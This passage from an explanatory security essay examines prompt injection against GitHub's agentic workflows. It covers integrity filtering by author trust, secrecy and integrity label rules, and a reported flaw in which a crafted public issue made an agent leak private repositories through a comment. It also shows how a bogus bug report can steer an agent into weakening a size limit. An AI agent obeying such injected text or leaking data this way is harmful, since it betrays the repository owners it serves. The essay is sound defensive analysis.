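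In Hardy's terms, the licence to write no longer belongs to the agent but to the job that applies its requests. That job could become a confused deputy too if it carried out every request from the agent. GitHub's checks limit the kind and number of requests but don't establish whether a maintainer or a stranger is behind a given request, so the filter at the start has to help establish that.

GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a filter that ranks code merged by maintainers highest, followed by text from owners and collaborators, then other contributors, then people with no history in the project. A team might let a code review agent see only merged material. For triage, GitHub Next suggests letting the agent see text from contributors but not from unknown accounts. This would stop an attacker with a new account, but it would also hide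 every new user's first bug report.

A maintainer can approve a particular issue for the agent by adding a label or an emoji reaction. This has the same problem Eykholt and colleagues found in IBM's assistant, where a maintainer's tag counted as consent to an issue that could contain invisible text.

In July 2026 Noma Security disclosed that a crafted issue in a public repository could lead an Agentic Workflow to leak data from private ones, as SiliconANGLE reported in *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026). An agent that can do this has all three powers in Meta's rule. Read-only access doesn't prevent the leak, because the agent only has to read the private data and post it in a comment it is allowed to make.

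The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports Noma's view that nobody can fix the flaw in code. That is probably right about the model's readiness to follow the issue, but software outside the model can still stop the leak. The simplest measure is to let the workflow read only the repository it works on. GitHub Next describes a more flexible one, in which the agent and every place it can write to carry labels for secrecy and for integrity, meaning trustworthiness. The agent may write somewhere only if:

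- secrecy labels of the agent ⊆ secrecy labels of the destination
- integrity labels of the destination ⊆ integrity labels of the agent

An agent that has read a private repository carries that repository's secrecy label. Public comments lack that label, so the first condition prevents a leak by stopping the agent from posting one. The second condition works much like the privilege-drop rule, because an agent that has read a stranger's text loses the integrity it needs to write to the main branch. At the time of GitHub Next's description, the system used integrity labels to filter what the agent read, and it tracked secrecy labels but did not yet enforce them.

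### When the outsider's report should shape the code

All these controls work best when the outsider's text should have no influence on the action, but a bug report is supposed to influence the patch. Suppose a library refuses to open archives above a certain size because a huge one could exhaust a server's memory. A stranger reports that the library rejects valid archives and asks for a higher limit. The report contains no hidden text and no instructions for a model.

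Under the privilege-drop rule, the agent raises the limit in a fork and opens a pull request, as the stranger could have done. The Rule of Two keeps secrets away from the agent, but the task doesn't involve any. CaMeL can follow a plan to read the report, have the quarantined model write a patch and propose the result. It tags the patch as coming from untrusted text, but it would tag every other patch based on an outsider's report the same way. The policy therefore has to let this patch through unless it refuses them all, which would stop the agent from fixing reported bugs.

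Limiting how much text gets through doesn't solve the problem either, because the false claim fits easily into one of Twin Agent's hints. Type-directed separation would keep the claim from the planning agent but still direct that agent to the size limit as a suspected fault. The agent might recognise the limit's purpose and leave it alone, or it might suggest raising the limit, and the judge that picks the plan has read the stranger's report. Jacob and colleagues say that their method doesn't prevent manipulation through misinformation, and they place bogus reports outside the definition of prompt injection. Their 0% therefore covers commands to create an unrelated file, not reports like this one.

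Permissions can't distinguish a good patch from a bad one, because both need the same permissions to change the same file. An honest user with a large archive could also have written the same report, word for word. Identifying the author as hostile would be a useful warning, but the patch would be just as dangerous if the author meant well.

Someone has to find out whether the old behaviour was wrong. Reproducing the problem only confirms that the library rejects large archives. An existing test that expects the rejection, or a note from the maintainer who added the limit, would be better evidence. A team could give a second agent only merged code and documentation and ask it whether the patch contradicts them. If nobody wrote down why the limit exists, a reviewer has to decide, and may not know the reason either.

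Restricting the agent still makes that review easier. If the agent had no secrets and couldn't push to the project's branches, the reviewer can concentrate on the patch without wondering what else the agent did. A project that automatically merges such patches loses most of this protection, because the stranger's change then enters the main branch even though neither the stranger nor the agent had permission to put it there.
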